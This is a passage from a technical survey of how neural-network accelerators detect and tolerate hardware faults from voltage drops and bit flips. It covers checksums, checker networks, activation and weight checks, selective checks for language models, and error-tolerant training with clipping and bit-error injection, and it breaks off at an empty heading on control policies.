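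A second, weighted sum can locate an error. In the matrix example, this sum multiplies the first output by 1 and the second by 2 before adding them. The correct weighted total is 3 + 18 = 21, which can also be predicted from weighted row sums. If the second output is 25 instead of 9, the weighted total becomes 53. The weighted total is then 32 too high and the plain total 16 too high. Since 32 / 16 = 2, the second output is wrong, and subtracting 16 from it corrects the error.

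Zhao and colleagues assume at most one fault per convolution when they analyse such repairs, which is reasonable for stray particles but not for a voltage drop that affects many multipliers. Suppose the first and third outputs of a layer are both too large by 16. The plain total is off by 32 and the weighted total by 16 + 48 = 64. Since 64 / 32 = 2, the repair subtracts 32 from the second output. Both totals then match, but the layer has three wrong values. Hari, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) use checksums only for detection in *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques*, partly because they found no evidence that built-in correction is sufficient for real hardware errors. After a voltage fault, recomputing the layer is safer than correcting it from checksums, provided the voltage has recovered.

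### Cost and layer size

A layer with n inputs and m outputs needs n × m multiplications, and the prediction needs n more, for a relative overhead of 1/m. That is 50% in the example with two outputs but only 0.1% in a layer with 1,000. Adding up the outputs takes about 1/n as many additions as the layer itself, so this overhead also shrinks as the layer grows. Rinkinen and colleagues found that the overhead on a graphics processor was 7% for the small network LeNet and less than 4% for the much larger VGG-16.

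In a convolution with K filters, the summed filter increases the number of multiplications by a fraction 1/K, or about 1.6% for 64 filters. Hari and colleagues also describe a combined test that sums the input patches as well as the filters. It calculates the expected sum of all the layer's outputs with a single sum of products, so it needs no extra convolution.

Running time can grow much more than the operation count. Hari and colleagues counted less than 7% extra arithmetic for the summed-filter test, but the larger convolutions added 42% to the running time of VGG-16. Graphics processors handle filters in blocks, and a few extra filters can require a whole new block. In versions of the network with unimportant filters removed, the increase fell to 2% or 10%. They estimated that the combined test would add 6% to 23% in total if the software built the test into the convolution. Zhao and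 colleagues measured an overhead of 4% to 8% on ordinary processors, including the time spent correcting injected errors.

### Errors that pass the test

A checksum misses errors that cancel, because they leave the sum unchanged. If the outputs 3 and 9 become 19 and −7, they still add up to 12. The summed-filter test compares each output position separately, so it misses only errors that cancel at the same position. The combined test compares one number per layer, so errors anywhere in the layer can cancel. Random errors will seldom cancel exactly, and a voltage glitch gives an attacker little control over the size of an error.

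The summed-filter test misses a corrupted input when the outputs and the prediction both use it. If x changes from (1, 2) to (1, 3), the outputs become 3 and 13, the prediction becomes 16, and the test passes. Hari and colleagues flipped single bits in a convolution, and the summed-filter test detected every flip in the outputs and in nonzero weights but none in the inputs. The combined test detected flips in all three places because it used input sums computed before the fault.

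The same weakness appeared when the team exposed graphics processors to a particle beam with the chips' internal error correction switched off. The summed-filter test missed some errors in which both the outputs and the checksum were wrong, a pattern that indicates damaged inputs. The combined test missed none of the errors. This is encouraging, but the team set all inputs to 1, and particles do not disturb a whole chip at once as a voltage drop does.

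Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, so an error that one check misses becomes a consistent input to the next. A check at the end of the network therefore cannot replace checks at earlier layers.

Nonlinear layers need separate protection. Many networks use a step called ReLU, which replaces negative outputs with zero. Applied to 3 and −5 separately, ReLU gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but applied to their sum, −2, it gives 0. The checksum test must therefore run before ReLU, on the raw results of the convolution. Hari and colleagues propose duplicating the operations that checksums cannot cover, which make up less than 1.4% of the computation in two common image networks. Rinkinen and colleagues duplicate them with two different pieces of code, to make identical errors less likely. Later work has also tried comparing the main network's answers with those of a smaller second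 network, called a checker network.

Control faults can defeat the test in other ways, because a matching checksum shows that the numbers are consistent, but not that the accelerator ran the right operation on the right data. If the hardware skips a layer, the memory may still hold the previous image's outputs and a checksum that matches them. If a fault sets both the outputs and the predicted checksum to zero, they also match.

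The comparison itself can fail. *SYNFI* (2022) analyses OpenTitan, an open-source security chip with two cores in lockstep. If an attacker has already flipped a bit in the main core's instruction address, one further fault can suppress the error signal. Mitra and McCluskey recommend self-checking comparators, which protect against single faults in the comparator. Rinkinen and colleagues send the graphics processor's checksums to the computer's main processor, so the comparison does not run on the undervolted chip.

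Even without a fault, the comparison may contain a programming error. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, found that his analysis code failed to count some errors large enough to make the result non-finite. This lowered the measured detection rate by up to 14 percentage points in some tests.

### Exact integers and rounded numbers

Integer addition gives the same total in any order, so a checksum test on integers can require an exact match. Any difference, however small, then indicates a fault, and rounding never causes a false alarm. The hardware only needs enough bits to hold the totals. A product of two 8-bit numbers fits into 16 bits, and Hari and colleagues calculate that a sum of N such products needs up to 16 + log₂(N) bits. An output that adds up 4,608 products fits into 32 bits, but the total over 512 filters may need 38. Hari and colleagues use 64 bits for the totals.

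Floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of significant digits and an exponent, are harder to check because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding 8 to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The two totals differ by 10 although nothing has failed. A floating-point test therefore needs a tolerance, and it will miss any error smaller than that tolerance.

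The standard formula bases the checksum tolerance on the number of products in each sum multiplied by the relative rounding error of the number format. Khosla explains that the formula is valid only if this value is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, the value is about 0.0005 in 32-bit format but about 32 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, so the formula is useless for bfloat16 sums of this length.

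Khosla instead measured the rounding differences in 20,000 fault-free matrix multiplications on a graphics processor and extrapolated a tolerance that should give one false alarm per million multiplications. He then flipped bits in finished results, and the test caught 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent (76%), short of the 90% target he had set in advance. It caught none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest digits. Such small errors will usually be harmless to a neural network, but some of the missed exponent flips may not be.

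*V-ABFT* (2026), which adapts the tolerance to the variance of the data, reports better results for the most damaging errors. The method caught every flip in the four highest exponent bits listed but fewer in the lower ones, so its results are consistent with Khosla's average over the whole exponent. It raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per configuration, but the true rate could still be as high as about three in 100,000, well above Khosla's target.

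*V-ABFT* reports that larger matrices make errors in low bits harder to detect, while Khosla found no change when he made the sums 16 times longer. He kept the output size fixed, which may explain the difference.

Checksums performed worse on faulty machines than in either set of simulated bit flips. Khosla cites a test by Ma and colleagues on 15 production machines with known hardware faults. The checksums missed the corruption on 14 of them, even though the test used the 32-bit format, for which the standard tolerance is valid. Ma and colleagues attribute this to errors small enough to be mistaken for rounding.

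## Simulated faults: cheaper forms of redundancy

Duplicating a whole network doubles the computation, and checksums cover only its linear layers. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that need less computation but still catch most of the errors that matter. They have tested nearly all of these checks in software, by flipping bits in a running network and counting how many of the resulting errors each check detects.

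### How software fault injection works

A fault-injection program runs a network on working hardware and changes some of the network's numbers during the run. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, describe such a tool for language models. It attaches short functions, called hooks, to the network's layers. A hook that runs after a layer flips a bit in the layer's output, which imitates an arithmetic fault. A hook that runs before the layer flips a bit in one of its weights, which imitates a memory fault. The researchers then compare the final answer with that of a fault-free run. To keep the comparison fair, the tool always picks the model's most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so a prompt gives the same answer in every fault-free run.

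The fault-injection tool adds only 10% to 15% to the running time, so researchers can run far more trials than they could on a laboratory bench.

Every such experiment needs a fault model, a set of assumptions about where faults occur, how many there are and whether they are related. Huang and colleagues inject one fault per trial. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists voltage noise as one cause of errors and simulates the errors as multiple bit flips in a model's parameters, at a set bit error rate. In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) decide at random, separately for each weight or activation, whether to flip one of its bits. This makes the faults independent of each other, whereas a real voltage drop slows many circuits at once.

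### A small network that checks a large one

*DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an early alternative to full duplication. A small checker network processes the same input as the main network, and a comparator compares their predicted classes. If the classes match, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, the main network processes the input again, and the system accepts the second answer whether or not it matches the checker's.

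The checker is less accurate than the main network, so the two will sometimes disagree when nothing has failed. With faults rare, the cost is

extra computation = checker's share of the main network's computation + share of inputs on which they disagree

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a nearly perfect main network. A checker 1% of its size that is right 80% of the time has an overhead of 1% + 20% = 21%. The overhead is 13% for a checker of 5% that is right 92% of the time, and 16% for a checker of 10% that is right 94% of the time. The mid-sized checker therefore has the lowest overhead, even though the largest is more accurate.

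To find the best size, the team scales the width of every layer by a factor α. The amount of computation then shrinks to α², because it depends on the product of a layer's input and output widths. They approximate the rate of agreement as b − a/α, with a and b fitted to a few trial checkers, so that

extra computation = α² + 1 − b + a/α

This is smallest when α is the cube root of a/2. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a is 0.003 and b is 0.94, so the best α is about 0.11 and the formula predicts about 10% extra computation. The measured figure was 9.2%. Needless recomputation accounted for 8.4 points of that, and the checker itself added almost no computation.

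The team trains the checker both to classify correctly and to imitate the main network's outputs. Imitation helps even when the main network is wrong, because a checker that makes the same mistake does not trigger a recomputation.

The design also accounts for how serious each mistake is. Reading a "Stop" sign as "Yield" is far more dangerous than the reverse. The designer assigns a severity to each possible confusion, and injection experiments measure how often faults cause it. The risk is severity multiplied by frequency. Classes can share a label in the checker if confusing them carries little risk. For instance, a checker that labels both cats and dogs as "pet" cannot detect a fault that turns a cat into a dog, but its output also no longer conflicts with the main network's over which animal is shown.

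On CIFAR-10, merging the ten classes into eight groups cut the extra computation from 9.2% to 6.9%, while cost-weighted coverage fell only from 86.9% to 86.1%. The team assigned low costs to the quarter of classes that the network identified least precisely and high costs to the rest, rather than basing the costs on a safety analysis.

The next table gives results with all mistakes weighted equally. It compares DeepDyve with an activation range check, which raises an alarm when a layer's output is more than 10% beyond the limits recorded in normal use. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs, and CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet contain photographs in 100 and 200 classes. The chosen faults come from a published method that searches for the most damaging bits.

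| Data | DeepDyve, extra computation | DeepDyve, random faults caught | Range check, random faults caught | DeepDyve, chosen faults caught | Range check, chosen faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.1% | 75.9% | 9.1% | 97.9% | 44.5% |
| GTSRB | 2.6% | 94.9% | 3.2% | 99.2% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.4% | 80.8% | 13.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36.8% | 83.0% | 12.7% | 99.98% | 99.9% |

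Li and colleagues summarise their results as a 90% reduction in risk for about 10% more computation. Under random faults, with all mistakes counted equally, only the traffic-sign dataset reaches that standard. CIFAR-100 reaches it (a 90.7% reduction for 9.9% more computation) when the designer ignores mistakes for the three quarters of classes that the network identifies least precisely. The claim is fair for a network that is already accurate on the classes that matter, but not for networks in general.

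The chosen faults were easier to catch than the random ones because they changed the network's internal values more. However, they were chosen to damage the main network, not to get past the checker.

### When the voltage drop outlasts the check

DeepDyve's recovery step assumes that the same fault will not occur in two consecutive runs. Li and colleagues state this assumption and give the example of Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows and can take minutes to prepare.

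Voltage faults do not have this limitation. The *DeepStrike* attack delivered 4,500 glitches during a single layer, so an attacker could also glitch the second run. Under steady undervolting, the voltage is still low when the second run starts. DeepDyve does not check the second result, so it can detect the fault and still output a wrong answer.

Repeating a computation does not reveal a corrupted stored weight, even if the attacker injects no further faults, because the second run reads the same wrong value. The same applies to weights corrupted by Rowhammer, however long the attack takes to prepare. The coverage figures in the table are for detected failures, not corrected ones.

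Reloading the weights from a trusted copy before the second run would remove stored errors but delay the result. The system could also compare the second answer with the checker's and withhold it if they still differ. But on CIFAR-10 the two networks give different answers for 8.4% of inputs even without a fault, so the system would withhold answers for about that share of valid inputs.

A voltage drop that affects only the checker causes just a delay, because the main network runs again. If the drop corrupts both networks, the first comparison misses the error only if both choose the same wrong class. Li and colleagues estimate the chance of this at 8.9% for CIFAR-10, 2.8% for the traffic signs and 0.5% for Tiny-ImageNet. They consider the danger negligible because random faults seldom change either network's answer. That reasoning does not apply to an attacker who can make both networks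 fail at will, and who would succeed about once in 11 attempts on CIFAR-10. The estimate also treats the two errors as independent, so it will be too low if a drop tends to push both networks towards the same class.

The checker's small size helps against short glitches. If the same hardware runs the networks one after the other, the checker runs for about 1% of the time, so a glitch at a random moment will probably miss it. Li and colleagues also suggest running the checker in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor. The enclave keeps other software away from the checker but does not give it a separate power supply.

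### Reference inputs and activation rates

A year later, Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues at Delft University of Technology proposed two detectors that need neither a second network nor retraining, in *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* (2021). They tested the detectors on three image classifiers by changing weights and biases at random.

The deterministic detector stores one reference image and the network's 1,000 output scores for it. From time to time, the network processes the image again, and any difference in the scores reveals a fault. The detector raised no false alarms. It missed about a third of single faults in two of the networks, but only one missed fault in all the tests affected the network's answer.

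A reference image can reveal only faults that are present when it runs, so this check suits corrupted weights but misses a timing fault that affected only the user's image. Running the reference after every inference would roughly double the computing time and still miss a fault that had already passed. Steady undervolting is an intermediate case because the voltage is still low when the reference runs, but the reference image may not produce the long carries that make another image fail.

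The statistical detector examines the user's own inference, calculating the share of each layer's outputs that are greater than zero. If 100,000 of the 290,400 outputs in AlexNet's first layer are positive, the share is 0.344. The team measured the mean and standard deviation of each layer's share on 1,000 fault-free images. In one typical setting, the detector raises an alarm when any layer's share is more than three standard deviations from its mean.

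Köylü and colleagues report coverage above 96%, but they count undetected harmless faults as covered. In AlexNet, a single fault changed the top answer in only 1.7% of runs, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 98.3%. Their detector scored 99.2%, which means it missed harmful faults in 0.8% of runs and caught them in 0.9%, or about half. By the same calculation, with ten faults it caught 78% of harmful cases in AlexNet and 94% in GoogLeNet, a deeper network. The false-alarm rate was between 1.6% and 3.8%.

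This detector could in principle respond to arithmetic faults as well as wrong weights, but the team tested it only on wrong weights. A fault must change the sign of many outputs to be detected, and a fault near the end of the network has few later layers to spread through. In software, the check adds less than 2% to the running time. In hardware, it adds 0.46% to the accelerator's logic if a look-up memory does the counting, or 32% if an adder does.

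Köylü and colleagues suggest running the statistical detector continuously and the reference image only after an alarm. This would eliminate false alarms, but it would also dismiss a genuine alarm about a brief voltage drop, since the network would process the reference image correctly after the voltage recovered.

### Range checks and weight signatures

A range check detects both wrong weights and wrong sums, but only if they produce abnormally large values. This is a serious restriction in 8-bit networks, where the number format limits how large a value can become. Li and colleagues found that in one such network, the largest activation in failed runs never exceeded the normal limit.

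A range check can catch more errors if it runs before the accelerator rounds its sums to 8 bits, as in *CREATE*'s circuit, but it still misses wrong values within the normal range.

Weight signatures protect the stored network. RADAR and HASHTAG, two schemes from 2021, compute short signatures from the clean weights before deployment and compare them with signatures of the weights in use. RADAR computes them for groups of weights and sets a group to zero if its signature no longer matches. HASHTAG focuses on the layers where faults do the most harm.

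The simplest signature would be a sum of the weights. As with a checksum, errors that cancel each other out would leave the sum unchanged, so a practical signature has to make such cancellation less likely.

Signatures cannot detect arithmetic faults. If a voltage drop makes the accelerator compute 3 × 2 as 70, the weights are still correct and the signature matches. Signatures may also miss errors in transfer. If the system checks the weights in off-chip memory, an attack such as Deep-Dup can corrupt them afterwards, on their way to the chip. To catch these errors, the accelerator has to check the on-chip copy whenever new weights arrive.

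More recent work applies weight protection to language models. *LM-Fix* (2025) reports detecting up to 99% of single bit flips and nearly all errors involving more than two flips, while increasing running time by about 1% to 7.7%. It also stores compact redundant data that it can use to rebuild up to 50 corrupted parameters per layer without reloading the model. *BitFlipScope* (2025) locates the damaged part of a model. Replacing the damaged parameters from a clean copy restored full accuracy. When no clean copy was available, weakening the influence of the faulty part recovered more than 80% of the lost performance.

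### Selective checks for language models

A conventional checksum test triggers a recomputation for every error it finds, including the many that would not affect the answer. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) aimed to recompute only when errors were likely to matter. They first injected errors into the matrix multiplications of two language models to see which parts of the models could tolerate them.

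The most sensitive multiplications were those followed by normalisation, a step that subtracts the mean of a set of values and divides by their standard deviation. For example, the values 1, −1, 1 and −1 have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalisation leaves them unchanged. If an error turns the first value into 101, the mean becomes 25 and the standard deviation about 44. Normalisation then changes the three correct values as well, and the third goes from 1 to −0.55.

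Other parts of the model, such as those that compute the "keys" and "values" used by the attention mechanism, tolerated a few large errors or many small ones. A moderate number of medium-sized errors did the most harm. ReaLM's circuit therefore compares checksums column by column, adds up the differences and sets a threshold:

threshold = b − (a − 1) × log₂(total difference)

It then counts the errors above the threshold and triggers a recomputation if there are more than the permitted number. The team used injection experiments to choose a, b and the permitted number separately for each part of the model.

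At 0.72 V instead of the normal 0.9 V, errors in one part of a small model, OPT-1.3B, raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 18.54, compared with 0.29 when ReaLM was used. ReaLM's circuit adds 1.42% to the area and 1.79% to the power. It saved up to 35.8% of the energy compared with earlier methods for the most tolerant part of the model, but only about 2% to 3% for the sensitive parts, which have to run at 0.82 V or more.

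These figures come from circuit and software simulations with random bit flips in the sums and none in memory. They also assume that recomputation runs at normal voltage. A chip that lowered its own voltage to save energy can raise it again, but a chip under attack may not be able to. Tolerating a few large errors is also riskier under attack, because an attacker might place them where they do more harm than the randomly placed errors in the experiments.

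ReaLM also does not cover computation that runs on separate vector units. A language model first processes the whole prompt, then generates its answer token by token. When it serves one user at a time, the second stage usually runs on those units. However, Xie and colleagues found that errors during the first stage are more harmful, because every later token depends on the stored results of that stage.

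Huang and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2026 and proposed generating the first token twice and comparing the results before continuing. This takes much less computation than generating the whole answer twice. But the second attempt reuses the stored results from processing the prompt, so an error in those would affect both attempts.

Huang and colleagues also recommend checksums only for layers whose output is no wider than their input, since these layers spread errors more. This largely agrees with ReaLM, where one of the most sensitive layers narrows the data. Normalisation also follows that layer, so either property could explain its sensitivity. The two studies differ on early layers, which were more vulnerable in ReaLM's experiments but showed some self-correction in the later study by Huang and colleagues. This may be because ReaLM's layer test flipped a high-order bit in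 many integer sums, while the later study injected single faults.

### Assigning sensitive layers to different hardware

Some devices divide a network between two or more accelerators. Fault-aware partitioning assigns each layer to an accelerator based on accuracy under faults as well as speed and energy. It adds no check at run time, so it can reduce the accuracy lost to faults but cannot detect them.

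*AFarePart* uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best assignments found so far. In simulation, its assignment raised AlexNet's accuracy under faults from 41.5% to 69.2%, a gain of 27.7 percentage points that the paper describes as a 27.7% improvement. It also reports that running time rose by about 9.7% and energy use by about 4.3% on average.

The fault model makes this result hard to interpret. *AFarePart* flips only the lowest four bits of 16-bit numbers, each with a probability of 20%. A later paper by the same team, Debnath and colleagues' *RAPID-DNN*, flipped one of the same four bits in 10% of values and found practically no loss of accuracy in any of five networks. *AFarePart* flipped about eight times as many bits, but even if all four flip, the value changes by at most 15 steps out of 65,536. The *RAPID-DNN* result casts doubt on how much of the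 27.7 points would appear on real hardware.

*RAPID-DNN* also tests higher-order bits. It first injects faults into one layer at a time to identify the two or three most sensitive layers, then focuses its search on them. With a random bit flipped in 10% of values, average accuracy rose from 47.5% to 57.3%; without faults, it was 80.4%. Running time increased by 2.4% and energy by 3.3%. At a fault rate of 1%, accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

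Moving a layer to another accelerator helps only if faults there are fewer or less harmful. Debnath and colleagues use a fault model that does not depend on the type of accelerator, so a designer would still need measured error rates for each accelerator. If both accelerators share a power supply, a voltage drop may affect both at once. *RAPID-DNN* excludes deliberate attacks. *AFarePart* includes them and proposes running a new search whenever accuracy falls too far, but a glitch would end long before the search finished.

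### Timed and correlated faults

Very different patterns of errors can have the same average rate. Suppose a layer computes a million sums per run, with an average error rate of 0.1%. If the errors are independent, nearly every run has between 900 and 1,100 of them. A voltage drop could produce the same average by causing no errors in 99 runs and 100,000 in the next. Limits tuned on the first pattern, such as ReaLM's permitted number of errors, may work badly on the second.

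Fault-injection programs corrupt only the values that researchers select. The comparator, the alarm and the control logic therefore always work in simulation, whereas a real voltage drop can disturb them just when they are needed. Researchers can simulate these faults too, but they have to guess how often these faults coincide with arithmetic errors.

Another assumption is that the fault will end, since DeepDyve needs an undisturbed second run and ReaLM needs the voltage to return to normal. On a real device, whether that happens depends on the regulator, the capacitors and what the attacker does next. Xie and colleagues went further than most by deriving error rates from circuit timing at each voltage, but they modelled a steady supply rather than a sudden drop. Debnath and colleagues acknowledge that random bit flips do not capture the electrical behaviour of a glitch, and leave physics-based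 fault models to future work.

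## Simulated faults: training networks to tolerate errors

Error-tolerant training aims to produce networks that still give the right answer when some of their bits are wrong, so that they need neither a second computation nor a recovery step. It is mostly meant for designers who deliberately lower the memory voltage to save energy and accept some wrong weights.

### The random bit-error model

In the usual fault model, every stored weight bit has the same probability p of being wrong, independently of the others. Stutz and colleagues also assume that a 0 is as likely to flip as a 1.

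A million 8-bit weights occupy 8 million bits, so at p = 1% about 80,000 bits are wrong. These errors affect about 77,000 weights, and the highest bit is wrong in about 10,000 of them. In the image classifier that Stutz and colleagues tested, errors at this rate were slightly stronger than the weights, with a signal-to-noise ratio of −0.65 decibels. The ratio was 33.6 decibels when the only noise came from storing the weights as 8-bit numbers.

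*BERRY* (Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2023), a study of drone control, relates p to the voltage using measurements from a memory chip made in a 14-nanometre process. At 86% of the lowest error-free voltage, about two bits in 100 million are wrong. The error rate rises to two in 100,000 at 80%, one in 90 at 71% and one in five at 64%.

### Robust quantisation

The method of Stutz and colleagues has three steps, and the first concerns how the chip stores weights. Quantisation turns each weight into an integer of m bits. The basic version divides the weight by a step size and drops the fraction:

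integer = weight / step, where step = largest weight / (2^(m−1) − 1)

With 8 bits and a largest weight of 1.27, the step size is 0.01. Flipping the lowest bit changes a weight by 0.01, and flipping the highest bit changes it by 1.28. The error from flipping any given bit therefore grows with the largest weight that shares the step size.

The main experiments use the CIFAR-10 photographs and a convolutional network with 5.5 million weights. With one step size for the whole network, the test error rose from 4.63% without faults to 86.01% at p = 0.05%. With a separate step size for each layer, it rose only from 4.36% to 5.51%, because a fault in a layer with small weights could no longer change a weight by as much as the largest weight in another layer.

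At p = 0.5%, the per-layer version still had an error of 24.76%. Fitting the range to each layer's actual minimum and maximum raised the error to 40.78%. Switching from signed to unsigned integers then cut it to 17.00%, and rounding to the nearest integer instead of dropping the fraction cut it to 11.28%. Stutz and colleagues attribute the problem with signed integers to the sign bit, which no longer matches the weight's sign when the range is off-centre. That can only be part of the reason, since flipping the highest bit moves a value by 128 steps in either format.

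None of these changes made much difference to accuracy without faults, so an ordinary test would not have revealed them. Two networks with 4-bit weights and weight clipping differed only in rounding. At p = 0.5%, the error was 7.71% with rounding and 90.36% without it, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

### Weight clipping

Weight clipping keeps every weight between −c and c throughout training, for some small limit c. It makes the network more tolerant of errors because of how the network compensates for the limit. Shrinking all the weights together would not help by itself, because the errors would shrink in proportion and the network would usually make the same decisions.

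Training rewards high confidence, which requires a large gap between the score of the correct class and the other scores. If no single weight can be large, the network has to build this gap from many weights. Suppose it must raise a score by 1 and all the relevant inputs are 1. It can use one weight of 1 or ten weights of 0.1. When the highest bit of a weight at the top of its range flips, the weight drops to about zero. At p = 1%, the single weight has a 1% chance of losing the whole score. With ten weights, the chance that at least one flips is almost 10%, but each flip removes only a tenth of the score. Losing half the score takes five flips at once, which happens about once in 40 million cases. The average loss is the same for both, but with ten weights the individual losses are usually small and rarely change the answer.

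Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by training the network to reach only 90% confidence. If training for high confidence spreads the weights, lowering the target should weaken the protection. With c = 0.15 and p = 1%, the error rose from 13.08% to 29.40%, as they expected.

Tighter limits somewhat reduce accuracy when there are no faults. With robust quantisation but no clipping, the network's error was 4.32% without faults and 32.05% at p = 1%. A limit of 0.1 changed these figures to 4.82% and 8.93%, and a limit of 0.05 to 5.44% and 7.18%. At 0.025 the network could no longer reach high confidence, and both figures got worse (7.10% and 8.18%).

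A single limit mainly constrains the layers whose weights are naturally large. Stutz and colleagues later gave each layer its own limit, in proportion to the usual range of its weights. One such network had an error of 4.71% without faults and 6.53% at p = 1%, both lower than for the network with a common limit of 0.05.

The gain also depends on the network's design. Stutz and colleagues use group normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics from the current image. When they replaced it with batch normalisation, a common alternative, the error at p = 1% rose from 8.93% to 18.32%. A designer therefore cannot assume that clipping will protect an existing network equally well.

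### Random bit error training

The third step adds bit errors to the training itself. It looks for the weights w that minimise

average over the training data of [loss with w + loss with w̃]

where w̃ is a copy of the quantised weights in which each bit has flipped with probability p. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and clip the weights.
2. Quantise the weights and compute the gradient of the loss.
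3. Flip random bits in a copy of the quantised weights and compute the gradient of the loss with this damaged copy.
4. Add the two gradients and use the sum to update the original, unquantised weights.

Each round draws new errors, so the network cannot adapt to a particular pattern. The first term of the objective preserves accuracy when there are no faults and makes training more stable. Errors from the beginning can prevent the network from learning at all, so on CIFAR-10 the bit flips start only once the loss has fallen below 1.75. Training takes roughly twice as much computation because each batch requires two gradients, but the finished network runs as fast as before.

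The table shows the test error on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit weights, averaged over 50 random error patterns. The networks in the last two rows were trained at p = 1%.

| Method | No faults | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantisation | 4.32% | 11.28% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| With clipping, one limit (0.1) | 4.82% | 6.95% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| With clipping, a limit per layer | 4.96% | 6.21% | 7.04% | 8.14% |
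| With one limit and bit error training | 4.90% | 6.36% | 7.41% | 8.65% |
| With a limit per layer and bit error training | 4.62% | 5.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |

Clipping provides most of the protection. At p = 1%, per-layer clipping reduces error by 25 percentage points, and bit error training reduces it by less than one further point. Training matters more at high bit error rates and with fewer bits per weight. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020) reports that, with bit error training, a network with 2-bit weights had an error of 0.9% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, at p = 12.5%. With clipping alone, the network did no better than chance.

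Results were weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A network with ordinary quantisation lost more than 7 percentage points of accuracy at p = 0.001%. The protected networks did better, but bit error training had a smaller advantage over clipping than it did on CIFAR-10. Stutz and colleagues take this as a sign that training with errors becomes more difficult on harder tasks.

In the 2020 paper, the method saves about 20% of the energy with an accuracy loss of less than one percentage point, or 30% with a loss of up to 2.5 points using 4-bit weights. Per-layer clipping later reduced these losses to 0.8 and 2 points. The savings are relative to the lowest error-free voltage. They come from a measured curve of energy per memory access against voltage, so they exclude the energy used for arithmetic.

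### Training on one chip's errors

A given chip tends to fail in the same cells, so a designer could measure its faulty bits and train the network around them. MATIC, an accelerator from 2018, uses this approach. Stutz and colleagues simulated it by training a network on one fixed pattern of errors at p = 2.5%. The test error was 7.87% on that pattern but rose to 14.14% at p = 1%, which corresponds to a higher voltage, even though all the remaining errors had been in the training pattern.

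Fewer errors therefore did more harm, probably because training had adjusted the healthy weights to offset particular wrong ones, and those adjustments no longer fit when some of the wrong weights became correct again. Clipping reduced the effect (8.50% error at p = 1%), but the clipped network's error was 61.59% with new random patterns at p = 2.5%. A network trained this way would need retraining for every chip and every voltage. It would also be a poor defence, because an attacker who raised or lowered the voltage would create conditions it wasn't trained for.

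Training on random errors made networks much more tolerant of real error patterns. Stutz and colleagues took maps of faulty cells from two chips and applied them in software. On the first chip, where the faults look random, the best network had an error of 7.58% at a fault rate of 2.75%. The second chip's faults line up in columns, so they can hit the highest bit of many weights at once. There the network had a similar error, 7.34%, at less than half the fault rate, 1.08%.

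### Chosen bit flips

Stutz and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the network, its weights and its number format, and may flip a limited number of bits, at most one per weight. The attack follows the gradient of the loss to find the most damaging flips within that budget. They then trained networks against it by replacing the random errors in the objective with chosen ones:

minimise over w the average of [largest loss that the permitted flips can cause]

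The next table gives the highest test error on CIFAR-10 found in 80 runs of the attack, for four budgets. All the clipped networks use a limit of 0.05. The network in the third row was trained with random errors at p = 2%, and the one in the last row with up to 160 chosen flips.

| Method | No faults | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantisation | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
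| With clipping | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| With clipping and random errors | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| With clipping and chosen flips | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

Training on random errors did almost as well as training on deliberately chosen ones. This surprised Stutz and colleagues, because training on images with random noise gives little protection against deliberately misleading images. They point to the number of errors during training. At p = 2%, about 880,000 bits are wrong, including 110,000 most significant bits, whereas the attacker changes a few hundred bits.

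Still, chosen flips remain far more dangerous than random errors. The best network in the earlier table had an error rate of 6.36% with 440,000 random errors. Even the network trained against chosen flips misclassified 26.22% of the images after 320 of them, about seven in every million bits.

Training against chosen flips helped more on handwritten digits. With 240 flips, the error was 41.66%, compared with 81.16% after random training, and it fell to 31.23% when the simulated attacker aimed at a particular wrong class. On Tiny-ImageNet, every protected network failed almost completely at 240 flips. Larger budgets during training did not solve the problem, because the networks then learned poorly.

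Protection against random errors also requires different evidence from protection against chosen flips. For random errors, a sample of 50 patterns gives a good estimate of the average, and statistics can bound how far the true average lies from it. For chosen flips, the worst case matters, and no number of failed attacks proves that a better one doesn't exist. For example, an attack on all the weights that tried to increase the loss raised the unclipped network's error to only 8.54%, so a tester who tried nothing else would have called the network robust. With the same budget, an attack that pushed every image towards one class raised the error to 91.18%.

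The clipped network was most vulnerable to the attack in its first convolutional layer, where 320 flips produced the error of 60.76%. Training on chosen flips reduced the effect of attacks on that layer to 12.33%, and the last layer became the most vulnerable.

### Control policies and language models

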